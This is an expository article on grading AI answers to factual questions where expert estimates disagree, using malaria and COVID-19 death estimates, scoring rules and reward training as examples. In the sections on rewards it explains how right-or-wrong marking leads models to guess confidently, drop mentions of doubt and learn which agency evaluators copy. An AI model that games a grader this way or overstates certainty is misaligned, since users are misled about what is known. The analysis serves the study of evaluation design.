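# Grading AI factual claims when expert estimates are uncertain and disagree

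## Marking an answer when the authorities disagree

People who build and test AI language models mark the models' answers to factual questions to measure accuracy and, in training, to change how a model answers. Marking is easy when somebody has recorded the right answer, but for many questions nobody has. Many countries do not register every death, for example, and nobody has a full list of the tigers in India. Specialists fill such gaps with statistical estimates, and respected groups often publish different ones. An evaluator then has to decide what counts as a good answer.

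The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that malaria killed 655,000 people in 2010, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated 1.24 million. Boerma and Mathers (2015), in *The World Health Organization and global health estimates*, give these figures as an example of how far the two bodies can differ. IHME's uncertainty interval, the range that should contain the true number 95% of the time if its model is right, was 0.93 to 1.69 million, according to The Lancet's *New estimates of malaria deaths* (2012). WHO's figure is well below that range. News outlets reported IHME's number as a correction of WHO's, and Lam (2012), in *Malaria Estimate Sausages by WHO and IHME*, asked which of the two was correct.

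A model asked the question could give a single figure, 655,000, or a range, say 600,000 to 1.7 million. It could also report that WHO estimated 655,000 and IHME estimated 1.24 million, and that no count exists to decide between them. A reader who knows the history would probably prefer this last answer, but a typical automatic marker gives it no credit.

### Whether anyone will ever see the true answer

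Some questions about deaths can be answered from records. Byass (2010) notes in *The Imperfect World of Global Health Estimates* that Sweden began recording every death by cause, age and sex about a century ago. A marker can therefore look up the number of Swedish deaths from a given disease. Doctors will have got some diagnoses wrong, but everyone can use the same count.

To mark a forecast, the marker only has to wait for the outcome. Nobody knows what inflation will be next year, but a statistical office will eventually publish a number. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the best available test as putting open questions to the forecaster, waiting until they resolve, and then scoring the predictions.

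Malaria deaths in 2010 are a harder case. A definite number of people died, but no one will ever measure it. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) illustrate this kind of ignorance with a coin that someone flips and covers before looking. The coin already shows heads or tails, so the probability of one half describes only what the observer knows. Byass likewise argues that no one can conclude which of two rival estimates of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth is more correct, because nobody would need the estimates if anyone could measure the number.

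Other questions have no single true number behind them, because the answer depends on a definition or on what would otherwise have happened. The number of unemployed people depends on how "unemployed" is defined. The average effect of a drug compares what happened to patients with what would have happened to them without it, and nobody observes both. Van der Bles and colleagues class such effects, along with the human share of global warming, as quantities that scientists can only estimate within a model. Two experts could agree on every observation and still give different answers. Counts of malaria deaths have a slight version of this problem, since a child may die with both malaria and pneumonia, and someone has to choose which to count.

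### Deference scoring and calibration-based scoring

A reference value is the answer that a marker compares with the model's answer. An answer key is the full set of reference values that a benchmark or training run uses. OpenAI's developer guide *Graders* describes a simple program that takes a reference answer and a model's answer and returns a grade from 0 to 1. The program works the same way whether the reference came from a register of deaths or from one side of a scientific dispute.

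Deference scoring means marking an answer by how closely it agrees with a chosen authority or with the consensus of experts. Evaluators seldom set out to do this, but they do it whenever they copy a figure such as 655,000 from a WHO report into an answer key.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions for a real grader of this type. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, has 1,000 short factual questions, and a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For numerical questions, the key gives an acceptable range, generally about 5% either side for quantities above 10,000. In one example, the key is 120,000 citations and the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000, so "119k" is correct and "113k" is incorrect. "Around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict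 the key. An answer that names several candidates also counts as not attempted, unless it ends by committing to one, in which case the grader marks only that candidate.

Haas and colleagues would have excluded the malaria question, because they removed numerical questions whose sources fell outside a 5% margin, but their marking rules can still be applied to it. With 655,000 as the reference value, the acceptable range runs from about 622,000 to 688,000. An answer that gives both estimates is correct if it calls WHO's the likelier one and incorrect if it prefers IHME's. It gets no credit for describing the dispute. Agreeing with WHO doesn't guarantee a correct mark either, because WHO revises its figures. Its 2018 report put deaths in 2010 at 607,000, according to *Mosquirix™ RTS, S/AS01 Vaccine Development, Immunogenicity, and Efficacy*. A model that repeated the later figure would be marked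 wrong against the earlier one.

Calibration-based scoring means marking the probabilities or ranges a model states, so that it scores best by stating its actual uncertainty. In a forecasting example from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the model gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right, after being told in the prompt that its reward depends on both. A wrong answer scores −1.25 at 50% confidence and, by the same formula, −1.81 at 90%, so overstating confidence in a wrong answer lowers the score.

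The table applies both methods to the malaria question, using the SimpleQA Verified rules for the two middle columns.

| Model's answer | Key holds WHO's figure | Key holds IHME's figure | Calibration-based, if someone knew the true number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 655,000 | Correct | Incorrect | Good only if the truth is very close, because the answer admits no doubt |
| 1.24 million | Incorrect | Correct | Good only if the truth is very close, because the answer admits no doubt |
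| 600,000 to 1.7 million, with 95% confidence | Not attempted | Not attempted | Good if the truth lies inside; a narrower range that still held it would do better |
| WHO estimated 655,000 and IHME 1.24 million | Not attempted | Not attempted | No mark until the model says how probable it finds different numbers |

The answer that reports the dispute does not score well in any column. It describes the dispute accurately, but it leaves the reader to guess how strongly the evidence supports each estimate. To earn a calibration-based mark, the model would have to add a probability, such as "a 60% chance that the true number was below a million".

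### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a weather forecasting method as calibrated if events that it gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. If a model claims to be 70% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Similarly, about 95 of every 100 ranges that a model states with 95% confidence should contain the true number. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because a calibrated model that is 70% sure will still be wrong 30 times in 100.

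A model can easily be calibrated without being informative. For example, it could answer every question about deaths from a disease with "between zero and eight billion, and I am certain". It would be right every time, so its certainty would match its record, but its answers would lack sharpness, which is how narrow or definite a stated range or probability is.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show the difference with a more sensible forecaster. In their simulation, the centre changes each round, and the outcome scatters around it with a standard deviation of 1. An "ideal" forecaster knows the centre and builds the forecast around it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the centre and issues the same forecast every time, based on the long-run record. Both forecasters' 95% ranges contain the outcome 95% of the time, so both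 are calibrated in the sense that matters here. But the ideal forecaster's range is about 3.9 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's is about 5.5. A standard graphical check of calibration over 10,000 rounds could not distinguish the two.

The advice that follows from this is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) still states the aim in those terms. An evaluator can measure sharpness from the forecast alone, but needs both the forecasts and the outcomes to check calibration. Without knowing how many people died, an evaluator can tell only that a tight range around 655,000 is sharp.

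### How a mark becomes a reward

In training, the mark becomes a reward, a number given to each answer that the training process adjusts the model to increase. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop for right-or-wrong marking. The process picks a question and has the model generate several answers. A checking program gives each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. The process then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely, and moves on to the next question.

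Developers built this method on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and computer code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also counts factual questions among the domains with automatic verification, through "database lookup". *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly treats whether a search agent's final answer contains the correct fact as a yes-or-no question. That is reasonable for a question about a capital city, but the database's figure for malaria deaths is whichever estimate someone entered.

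Suppose the model produces eight answers to the malaria question. Three give 655,000, two give 1.24 million, two give a range and one reports the dispute. If the answer key uses WHO's figure, the three answers of 655,000 score 1 and the other five score 0, so training pushes the model towards 655,000 and away from everything else, including the range and the report of the dispute. With IHME's figure in the key, training pushes the model towards 1.24 million instead. The two runs produce models that give different numbers from the same evidence about malaria, and both runs discourage any mention of doubt.

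Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with a student sitting an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank. The student does best by guessing, and they argue that most tests of language models work like that exam. When a figure is disputed, the model is guessing which estimate the key uses. Suppose its information implies a 60% chance that the key holds WHO's number and a 40% chance that it holds IHME's. Answering with WHO's 655,000 scores 0.6 on average, and reporting the dispute scores 0. A model could therefore become very good at predicting which agency evaluators tend to copy from without estimating the number of deaths any more accurately.

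OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, advises developers to check whether qualified experts, working independently, arrive at the same answers, and to consider revising the task if they don't. This is good advice for developers who can choose their tasks, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose chatbot, whose users will ask about malaria even when the experts disagree.

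### The missing outcome

Calibration-based scoring rewards a model for admitting doubt, but it requires outcomes to compare the model's answers with. It works for forecasts because the outcome eventually becomes known. An evaluator grading claims about malaria in 2010 has no such outcome, and this is the central difficulty in grading claims on which expert estimates disagree.

Some checks are possible without knowing the true answer. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two forecasters who estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. One says 10% in half the cases and 70% in the other half, which averages 40%. The other always says 50%. They cannot both be calibrated, and this is clear before anyone knows how the investments turn out. To decide which forecaster to correct, though, Kong and colleagues assume that one of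 the two is already calibrated, or at least better calibrated than the other. The malaria estimates allow the same kind of inference. If both bodies meant the same thing by a malaria death, at least one of them must have missed the true number by 30% or more, but we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

Another approach is to use expert opinion in place of the outcome, but disagreement among the experts can then affect the measurement. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared the stated confidence of three small models with the majority vote of human annotators on 2,100 decisions in educational assessment. On the 1,887 decisions where the annotators were unanimous, one model, Claude Haiku, had a calibration error of 0.051, meaning that its confidence and its success rate differed by about 5 percentage points on average. On the 213 where they split two to one,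 the error was 0.209. The other two models also got worse, one from 0.066 to 0.374 and the other from 0.094 to 0.180. The study attributes part of the increase in error to appropriate doubt, which is plausible. A model that always gave the majority's answer at 67% confidence, matching the split among the humans, would be marked right every time and so look underconfident by 33 percentage points. But the models may also have been worse at the hard cases, and the error figures alone cannot separate the two explanations.

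The distortion is easier to see when the key uses a single authority. A model that gave WHO's figure for every disease with 99% confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated against a WHO key, however far WHO's figures were from the truth. The calibration score would measure the model's deference to WHO.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, openly accept the substitution. They ask forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers to questions whose outcomes will never be known. In their first study, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The researchers could compare accuracy only on questions whose outcomes became known.

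## How far published death estimates differ, and why

Copying a published estimate into the answer key does more harm on some questions than on others. The leading estimators almost agree on how many children die before age five, but their estimates of malaria deaths and of deaths among older children have differed by a factor of nearly two.

The table compares IHME's figures with those of WHO or the United Nations (UN) groups WHO works with. The figures for pneumonia and for ages 5 to 14 come from Mathers (2020), *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, and those for children under five come from Alkema and You (2012), *Child Mortality Estimation*. The COVID-19 row shows excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally have occurred. WHO's figure in that row comes from Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), *The WHO estimates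 of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, and IHME published its own in The Lancet the same year. Brackets show 95% uncertainty intervals.

| Deaths | WHO or UN | IHME | Larger figure divided by smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria, 2010 | 655,000 | 1.24 million (0.93 to 1.69 million) | 1.9 |
| All causes, ages 5 to 14, 2010 | 1.44 million | 817,000 | 1.8 |
| Pneumonia, under five, 2010 | 1.4 million | 850,000 | 1.6 |
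| COVID-19 excess deaths, 2020–21 | 14.83 million (13.23 to 16.58 million) | 18.2 million (17.1 to 19.6 million) | 1.2 |
| All causes, under five, 2010 | 7.6 million | 7.3 million (6.8 to 7.9 million) | 1.04 |

IHME's estimates are higher for malaria and COVID-19 and lower in the other three rows, so lowering them all by a fixed percentage would not reconcile the two sets of figures.

More than 100 countries lack reliable data on deaths by age, sex and cause, according to Boerma and Mathers. To estimate malaria deaths in such a country, a statistician first needs the total number of deaths at each age, often from the UN's population estimates. The statistician then needs evidence on what people died of, which may be only a few surveys and some hospital records. If there is none, the statistician uses data from countries that seem similar. The statistician must then assign each death to a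 single cause. Estimating deaths due to a pandemic or a cut in aid also requires estimating how many people would have died otherwise. Two competent groups can reach different results at any of these steps.

### Malaria and the causes of adult deaths

Most of the gap between the two malaria estimates is in deaths of people aged five and over. Boerma and Mathers report that IHME estimated 1.24 million deaths, more than half a million of them in this age group, while WHO estimated 655,000, with fewer than 100,000 in this group. The group therefore accounts for at least 400,000 of the 585,000 deaths separating the totals, and the estimates for children under five differ by no more than 185,000.

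Malaria specialists had long believed that few people in heavily affected areas die of the disease after childhood. Much of the evidence against that view comes from verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks the family about the symptoms before a death and a doctor or computer program names the most likely cause. The method can be used in villages where no doctor saw the patient. But an adult who died after a week of fever might have had malaria, typhoid or some other infection, and the family's account is often not enough to tell which. The rules for assigning a cause in such cases therefore have a large effect on the estimated number of malaria deaths.

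Mathers recalls that a WHO expert meeting attributed IHME's high estimate of adult deaths to the way IHME interpreted verbal autopsies. He is not neutral, since he managed WHO's work on the burden of disease from 2002 to 2018, but the explanation fits the age pattern.

The pneumonia gap had several causes. By Mathers's account, experts who compared the two estimates found that the groups had started from different totals for deaths among children under five. IHME had also accepted a wider range of verbal autopsies and death registrations, and the groups used different rules for deciding which cause takes precedence. A meeting convened by the Gates Foundation, which funds IHME, recommended running both groups' methods while adding and removing parts of the data, to find out how much each difference mattered. This never happened because IHME would not release its data or software.

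Both bodies have since revised their malaria figures. IHME's next estimate was 855,000 deaths for 2013. A real decline over three years may explain part of the drop from 1.24 million, but the new figure was below the lower end of the 2010 uncertainty interval. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) put deaths at 610,000 in 2024, up from 578,000 in 2015. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) was still using case numbers from that edition in October 2026.

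### A survey in Sierra Leone

Researchers can sometimes check a modelled figure with a household survey. Carshon-Marsh, Aimone and colleagues (2021), in *Child, maternal, and adult mortality in Sierra Leone*, surveyed about 343,000 people in 678 randomly chosen villages and city blocks. Interviewers asked each household about deaths in the previous three years, then returned to carry out verbal autopsies for those who had died before age 70. Two doctors, working separately, assigned a cause to each of 8,374 deaths. Malaria was the leading cause in every age group except newborns and accounted for 22% of the total. This scales up to 16,718 malaria deaths a year nationwide, compared with 9,111 in WHO's estimates.

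More than half of the survey's malaria deaths were of people aged five or over, the group on which IHME and WHO had differed widely in 2010. This is evidence that WHO's models underestimated malaria deaths among adults, at least in Sierra Leone.

The survey's malaria figure was still an estimate. The two doctors initially disagreed about 42% of the deaths, and a senior colleague had to decide more than half of those cases. The doctors also relied on the same kind of evidence that WHO's experts thought IHME had misread. Carshon-Marsh and colleagues reply that WHO's figures give no sign of a missing group of deaths from other acute infections, but their own comparison only partly supports them. The survey has more than twice WHO's number of deaths from "other infectious and parasitic diseases", which would be unexpected if the doctors had been misclassifying such deaths as malaria. But it also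 has about 3,900 fewer deaths from respiratory infections than WHO, and 1,700 fewer from diarrhoea, so some of the 7,600 extra malaria deaths may be deaths that WHO attributed to those causes.

The survey's researchers took total deaths in Sierra Leone from the UN's estimates and used their interviews only to divide that total by cause. WHO's total for deaths before age 70 was 56,775, so the researchers scaled WHO's figures up to match the UN's total of 76,939 before comparing them with their own. Without that adjustment, WHO's malaria figure would have been around 6,700.

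The survey gives good reason to doubt WHO's malaria figure for one country in about 2019. It can't show that IHME's global estimate for 2010 was right, and it doesn't justify multiplying WHO's global figure by 1.8, because the models may be more accurate in other countries. Given the survey, an evaluator could reasonably accept estimates further above WHO's figure than they otherwise would.

Deferring to an authority may not even produce a single answer. Carshon-Marsh and colleagues found two incompatible WHO figures for maternal deaths in Sierra Leone in 2020. WHO's general estimates of deaths by cause gave 1,192, while its joint exercise with other agencies gave 2,811. The same survey's figure was 1,317.

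Other checks suggest that some of IHME's estimates were too low. According to Mathers, later analyses of surveys put deaths at ages 5 to 14 much closer to the UN's 1.44 million than to IHME's 817,000. IHME also estimated fewer than 200,000 cases of childhood tuberculosis for 2013, although countries had notified about 350,000 to WHO the year before. Notifications don't measure total cases, because many go unnoticed, but an estimate below the number already found is very hard to defend.

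### Deaths under five and the choice of data

The UN and IHME world totals for deaths of children under five are so close that a marker with a 5% tolerance would accept either. Alkema and You compared the estimates for 186 countries and found 38 where the death rates for 2010 differed by more than 10% and by more than ten deaths per 1,000 births. In Somalia the gap was 78 deaths per 1,000. The UN's rate was at least 30% higher than IHME's in 13% of countries, and IHME's was at least 30% higher than the UN's in 8%, so many of the differences cancel in the total. The totals are also close because the UN and IHME were within 10% of each other on the number of deaths in India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ethiopia, where the most children died. A question about the world total would therefore look settled even though the estimates for some countries, such as Haiti, disagree.

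Alkema and You wanted to know whether the data or the statistical methods caused these gaps. (You worked for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, so this comparison also comes partly from one of the parties.) Both groups draw a smooth curve through scattered survey results, but with different techniques. For 36 countries, Alkema and You drew the curve in three ways:

- the UN's technique on the UN's data
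- the UN's technique on IHME's data
- IHME's technique on IHME's data

The first and second curves differ only in their data, and the second and third differ only in technique. For 2010, changing the data shifted the death rate by an average of 6.2 per 1,000 births, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across countries. Changing the technique shifted it by an average of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Data mattered more on both measures, though the standard deviations are the better guide because rises and falls cancel in the averages. There were exceptions, such as Pakistan, where the latest survey was several years old and the choice of technique alone moved the 2010 figure by about 20 deaths per 1,000. Alkema and You used IHME's data and method from the previous year because they could not get the current ones.

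Estimates often differ for mundane reasons, such as a survey or census missing from one group's data. For Turkey in 2010, the UN estimated 17.6 deaths per 1,000 births and IHME estimated 31.3. IHME's database lacked a 2008 survey that had found a rate of 24 for 2006. For the Comoros, IHME's data stopped in 1996, while the UN also had a census from 2003.

In other countries, the two groups deliberately used different data. The UN group dropped surveys whose results were consistently lower than those of other sources because it thought they had probably missed some deaths. IHME generally kept them. Neither rule is obviously wrong, but they can produce very different estimates. In Sierra Leone, where the UN left out a 2008 survey that IHME used, their estimates differed by 45 deaths per 1,000.

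Some disagreements concern deaths that surveys could not have recorded. Interviewers learn about children's deaths from mothers. A mother who has died of AIDS can't take part, and her children were more likely than others to have died. The UN group adjusted its estimates for this in 17 countries with high rates of HIV. IHME accepted some downward bias but didn't correct for it. In countries at war, UN statisticians also changed results on the advice of experts, while IHME mostly kept to the available data. Alkema and You admit that the UN's approach is more subjective but still prefer it where data are very poor. That seems fair, though it means the published figure depends partly on someone's judgement.

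### COVID-19 and the deaths that would have happened anyway

An excess-death estimate is the number of people who died minus the number who would have died without the pandemic. Statisticians have to estimate the second number because it can't be observed, and many countries can't supply the first number either.

WHO's estimate of 14.83 million deaths is 2.7 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths that governments reported. Msemburi and colleagues had monthly national death counts from only 100 countries, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For India, which accounts for almost a third of the world total, they used data from 17 of the 36 states and territories. Where they had no death counts, they predicted them using data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, test results, lockdown measures, temperature and national income.

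Predictions of this sort assume that countries with data resemble those without. That assumption is risky, because the ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths varied widely even among African countries with data. It was about 1 in Tunisia, 2.6 in South Africa, 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria. A statistician choosing a ratio for a neighbouring country could defend almost any value in that range.

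IHME's figures also stood out in countries with good records. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, compared IHME's estimates with those of WHO, The Economist, and the researchers Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak. IHME had the highest figure for nine of the ten countries in the sample with the most excess deaths by the end of 2021, while the other three sources were close together. For Denmark, IHME's estimate was up to ten times the others. Critics have argued that its figures for Denmark and sub-Saharan Africa were too high, and IHME has published a reply. Madden treated IHME as an outlier.

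IHME's researchers estimated expected deaths by averaging six models, giving more weight to those that had best predicted deaths in the year before the pandemic. Testing models on data they weren't fitted to is normally good practice, but a model that predicts one ordinary year well may still forecast the next two badly. The choice of source mattered much less for some questions than for others. When Madden ranked countries by excess mortality, every pair of sources had a rank correlation of at least 0.98, so an AI model asked which countries suffered most could use any of them.

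Italy's statistical office publishes daily counts of registered deaths, which makes it possible to see where the disagreement arises. In *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*, Ceccarelli, Dorrucci and colleagues (2022) ran three models on the same registered deaths and estimated between 164,000 and 193,000 excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 together. IHME estimated 259,000.

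The official Italian method subtracts the 2015 to 2019 average from registered deaths, which gives about 164,000 excess deaths. If IHME started from the same registered deaths, it must have expected some 95,000 fewer deaths over the two years than that average implies, or about 7% fewer. It is hard to see why deaths in a country with an ageing population would have fallen that far below their recent level. Registration data can't strictly refute IHME's estimate, since nobody observed Italy without a pandemic, but accepting the estimate would require believing in such a fall.

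The lower estimates also depend on modelling choices. When Ceccarelli and colleagues calculated expected deaths from data starting in 2011 instead of 2015, two of their three models gave much higher estimates of excess deaths. Deaths had been rising, so starting earlier added years with fewer deaths and lowered the expected number.

### The deaths from the US aid cuts

The same problem is more severe for deaths caused by the 2025 US foreign aid cuts. The best-known figure is a projection in The Lancet of about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with an interval of 8.5 to 19.7 million. The researchers compared countries over two decades to estimate how much lower death rates had been where the US aid agency, USAID, spent more per person, allowing for income and other differences. They then projected deaths to 2030 with and without the aid. Asterisk magazine published a lower forecast, and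 Reason magazine published criticism of the Lancet figure.

The estimates depend heavily on whether the aid caused the lower death rates. Countries that received a lot of American money often received money from other donors as well, and some were improving their own health services. A comparison that doesn't separate these influences will overestimate how many lives USAID saved. Donors also tend to send money where death rates stay high, which could make aid look less effective than it was. Statistical controls reduce both problems, but nobody can be sure that they remove them.

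Another way to estimate the total is to add up programmes one at a time. WHO cites modelling in which the US President's Malaria Initiative, the government's main malaria programme, prevented 107,000 deaths in a year. At that rate, closing it completely with no replacement would lead to roughly 640,000 deaths over six years, or about 5% of the Lancet total. The Lancet projection could still be right, because American aid also paid for HIV treatment, food and clean water, but those other programmes would have to account for the remaining 95% or so.

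The projection also depends on what happens after funding stops. WHO reports that aid from all donor governments fell by 21% from 2024 to 2025, that health systems have been disrupted, and that clinics face a greater risk of running out of supplies. It also reports that quick action kept most campaigns for bed nets and preventive medicine on track, and that some American funding has resumed through the State Department. A forecast will therefore be too high for some programmes if it assumes no replacement funding, and will miss patients who went without treatment in the meantime if it assumes smooth replacement.

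Even if every country had a perfect register of deaths by 2031, researchers would still have to estimate how many people would have died if the aid had continued. They could rule out projections that implied far more deaths than were registered, but supporters of a high and a low figure could both accept the register. Actual death records will be far from perfect, and the aid cuts have made the evidence worse. WHO reports that most planned surveys were cancelled or postponed.

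### What a 95% interval leaves out

An uncertainty interval assumes that the model behind it is correct, but its width can still reveal gaps in the data. Msemburi and colleagues estimated slightly more than a million excess deaths each for Russia and Indonesia. Russia had complete monthly records, and its interval runs from 1.05 to 1.10 million. The interval for Indonesia, which had only partial records, is much wider, from 0.75 to 1.29 million.

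The interval accounts for much less of the risk that the model is wrong. For Germany, WHO first estimated 195,000 excess deaths, with an interval of 161,000 to 229,000. Its statisticians had raised Germany's registered deaths for 2016 to 2018 because they believed the records were incomplete. This adjustment made deaths appear to dip in 2019. The flexible curve they used to predict expected deaths carried the dip forward, so expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 came out too low and the excess too high. When they removed the adjustment and used a straight line, the estimate fell to 122,000, with an interval of 101,000 to 143,000.

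The two intervals do not overlap, so anyone who trusted the first would have thought the later estimate almost impossible. A shortage of German data did not cause the mistake. WHO found it because the result looked odd for a well-studied country. A similar mistake in a country without death registration would probably have gone unnoticed.

Estimates of Italy's excess deaths in 2020 also differ, though no one made a mistake. One model gave 100,530, with an interval of about 96,800 to 104,400, while another gave 116,431 from the same registered deaths. The second figure is well outside the first model's interval because that interval doesn't account for the possibility that a different reasonable model would be better.

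Some published intervals are too narrow even for the uncertainty they are meant to cover. Carshon-Marsh and colleagues estimate Sierra Leone's maternal death rate at 510 per 100,000 live births, with an interval of 483 to 538. The interval is about as wide as it would be if they had counted 1,317 deaths, which is their national estimate. But the interviewers found only 141 maternal deaths, and chance variation in a number that small would by itself give a range of roughly 425 to 595. Even the wider range is far below WHO's estimate of 1,120, so the main conclusion still holds. But an AI answer that repeated the published interval would overstate the survey's precision.

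Estimators leave out model error because it is hard to quantify. They can calculate the effect of a small sample from the sample itself, but to include the chance that the model is wrong, they would have to list the alternatives and decide how probable each one is, which the data usually can't settle. IHME averaged six models to account for part of this uncertainty, but all six predicted expected deaths from earlier patterns, so they could all err in the same direction.

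### Why agreement between agencies is weak evidence

In Madden's comparison, three estimates of COVID-19 deaths broadly agreed and IHME's differed. The three were not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence against IHME's estimate than it seems. Ariel Karlinsky was an author of two of them, WHO's and the one he made with Kobak, and WHO's team also used death records that the pair had compiled. IHME's figures for Italy and Denmark look wrong mainly because they are hard to reconcile with registered deaths.

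Averaging several agencies' estimates reduces the error less when their errors are more strongly correlated. Suppose four agencies each have a typical error of 20%. If their errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 10%. For n estimates with the same typical error and a correlation of r between any two errors, the typical error of the average is the single-agency error multiplied by √[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]. With four agencies and a correlation of 0.75, the result is 18%. The three additional agencies reduce the error by only two percentage points, although their close agreement would make the average look very reliable.

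Nobody has measured these correlations for death estimates. They surely vary, but there are many reasons to expect them to be high. For example, Alkema and You note that the UN group and IHME both used the UN's population figures to convert death rates for children under five into numbers of deaths. If the UN overestimates the number of young children in Nigeria, both totals will be too high, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

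The borrowing is also circular. Msemburi and colleagues used rates of diabetes and heart disease from the Global Burden of Disease study, IHME's main project, to predict excess deaths in countries without records. They judged whether a country's registration was complete by comparing it with WHO's general estimates of deaths. Their results then went into later versions of those general estimates and into the UN's population figures, which other researchers use as a starting point, as the Sierra Leone team did with an earlier edition. An error in one estimate can therefore reappear in another agency's figures and be mistaken for confirmation.

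Disagreement can also disappear without anyone learning more about the deaths. In 2018, WHO and IHME agreed to produce a single study of the global burden of disease. *Metric partnerships* (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020) describes the agreement as an attempt to end a "Cold War" between them. Health ministries would find one set of numbers easier to use, but Boerma and Mathers had argued a few years earlier that investigating the differences had improved both sides' data and methods and drawn attention to how much data was missing. If the two bodies publish one malaria figure, an evaluator will no longer find a dispute to record, even though no more deaths have been counted.

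## What scoring theory says about an uncertain reference value

Weather forecasters have long dealt with a mild version of the malaria problem. Wind gauges and rain radars make errors, so a forecast's score depends partly on the instrument used to check it. Statisticians have worked out how these errors distort a score and how to correct for them, but the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and nobody knows that for estimates of malaria deaths.

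### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution Q cannot lower its expected penalty by stating some other distribution P:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P

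S(P, Q) is the average penalty for stating P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is strictly proper if stating Q gives a lower average penalty than stating anything else, so a forecaster who believes Q expects to do best only by stating Q.

For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "yes" and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Suppose a model's own estimate is a 70% chance that a claim is true. If it states p, its expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.7. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.30.

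Squaring the gap makes a large difference because the unsquared gap, |p − y|, is an improper scoring rule (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018, *Properization*). Under that rule, a model that is 70% sure has an expected penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, so it does best by claiming to be certain. The same is true of any model that is more than 50% sure.

The log score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability (or probability density, for a continuous quantity) that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A model's penalty is 0.36 if it gave the right answer a probability of 70%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The penalty has no upper limit, whereas a Brier score can't exceed 1.

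The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they can rank two flawed forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that unlimited data would not remove the disagreement. Suppose 99% of the claims in a set are true. One model assigns every claim a probability of 100%, and another assigns every claim 80%. The first has the better Brier score (0.01 against 0.046) but the worse log score (infinite against 0.24). An evaluator who chooses between these rules is deciding how heavily to penalize a single confident mistake.

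For a quantity such as a number of deaths, a model is more likely to give a range than a full distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend the interval score. For a range from l to u, stated with confidence 1 − α, and an outcome x, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − x, 0) + (2/α) × max(x − u, 0)

The model's penalty increases with the width of its range and, if the outcome falls outside, with the distance by which it missed. At 95% confidence α is 0.05, so each death outside the range adds 40 times as much to the penalty as a death of extra width. This multiplier makes the rule proper. Raising the upper end by one death adds 1 to the penalty but removes 40 whenever the outcome is higher still, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by raising the upper end until the chance of a higher outcome has dropped to 1 in 40,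 or 2.5%. By the same argument, the lower end belongs where the chance of a lower outcome is 2.5%.

Gneiting and Raftery tested the score on three methods of producing 95% ranges for an artificial time series, with 100,000 forecasts each. The ranges from all three methods contained the outcome about 95% of the time. Ranges based on the true distribution at each step had an average width of 4.00 and an average score of 9.55. Another method's ranges were narrower, 3.79 on average, so an evaluator who looked only at coverage and average width would have wrongly chosen it. Its average score was worse, at 10.64, because its ranges shrank to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

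Epidemiologists have used a version of this score for a problem similar to the malaria one. Teams predicting cases and deaths for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub submitted ranges at several confidence levels. The log score can't be calculated from those ranges alone because it needs a full distribution. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain how to combine the interval scores into a weighted average. That average can be split into a part for the width of the ranges and separate penalties for predicting too many and too few.

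### Marking against an imperfect measurement

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by honestly predicting whatever value the evaluator scores them against. If that value is a faulty measurement, they do best by predicting the measurement rather than the truth. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that proper rules can then favour a forecaster whose forecasts of the truth are worse. Scores also change with the quality of the observations, so a new instrument can hide a real change in forecasting skill.

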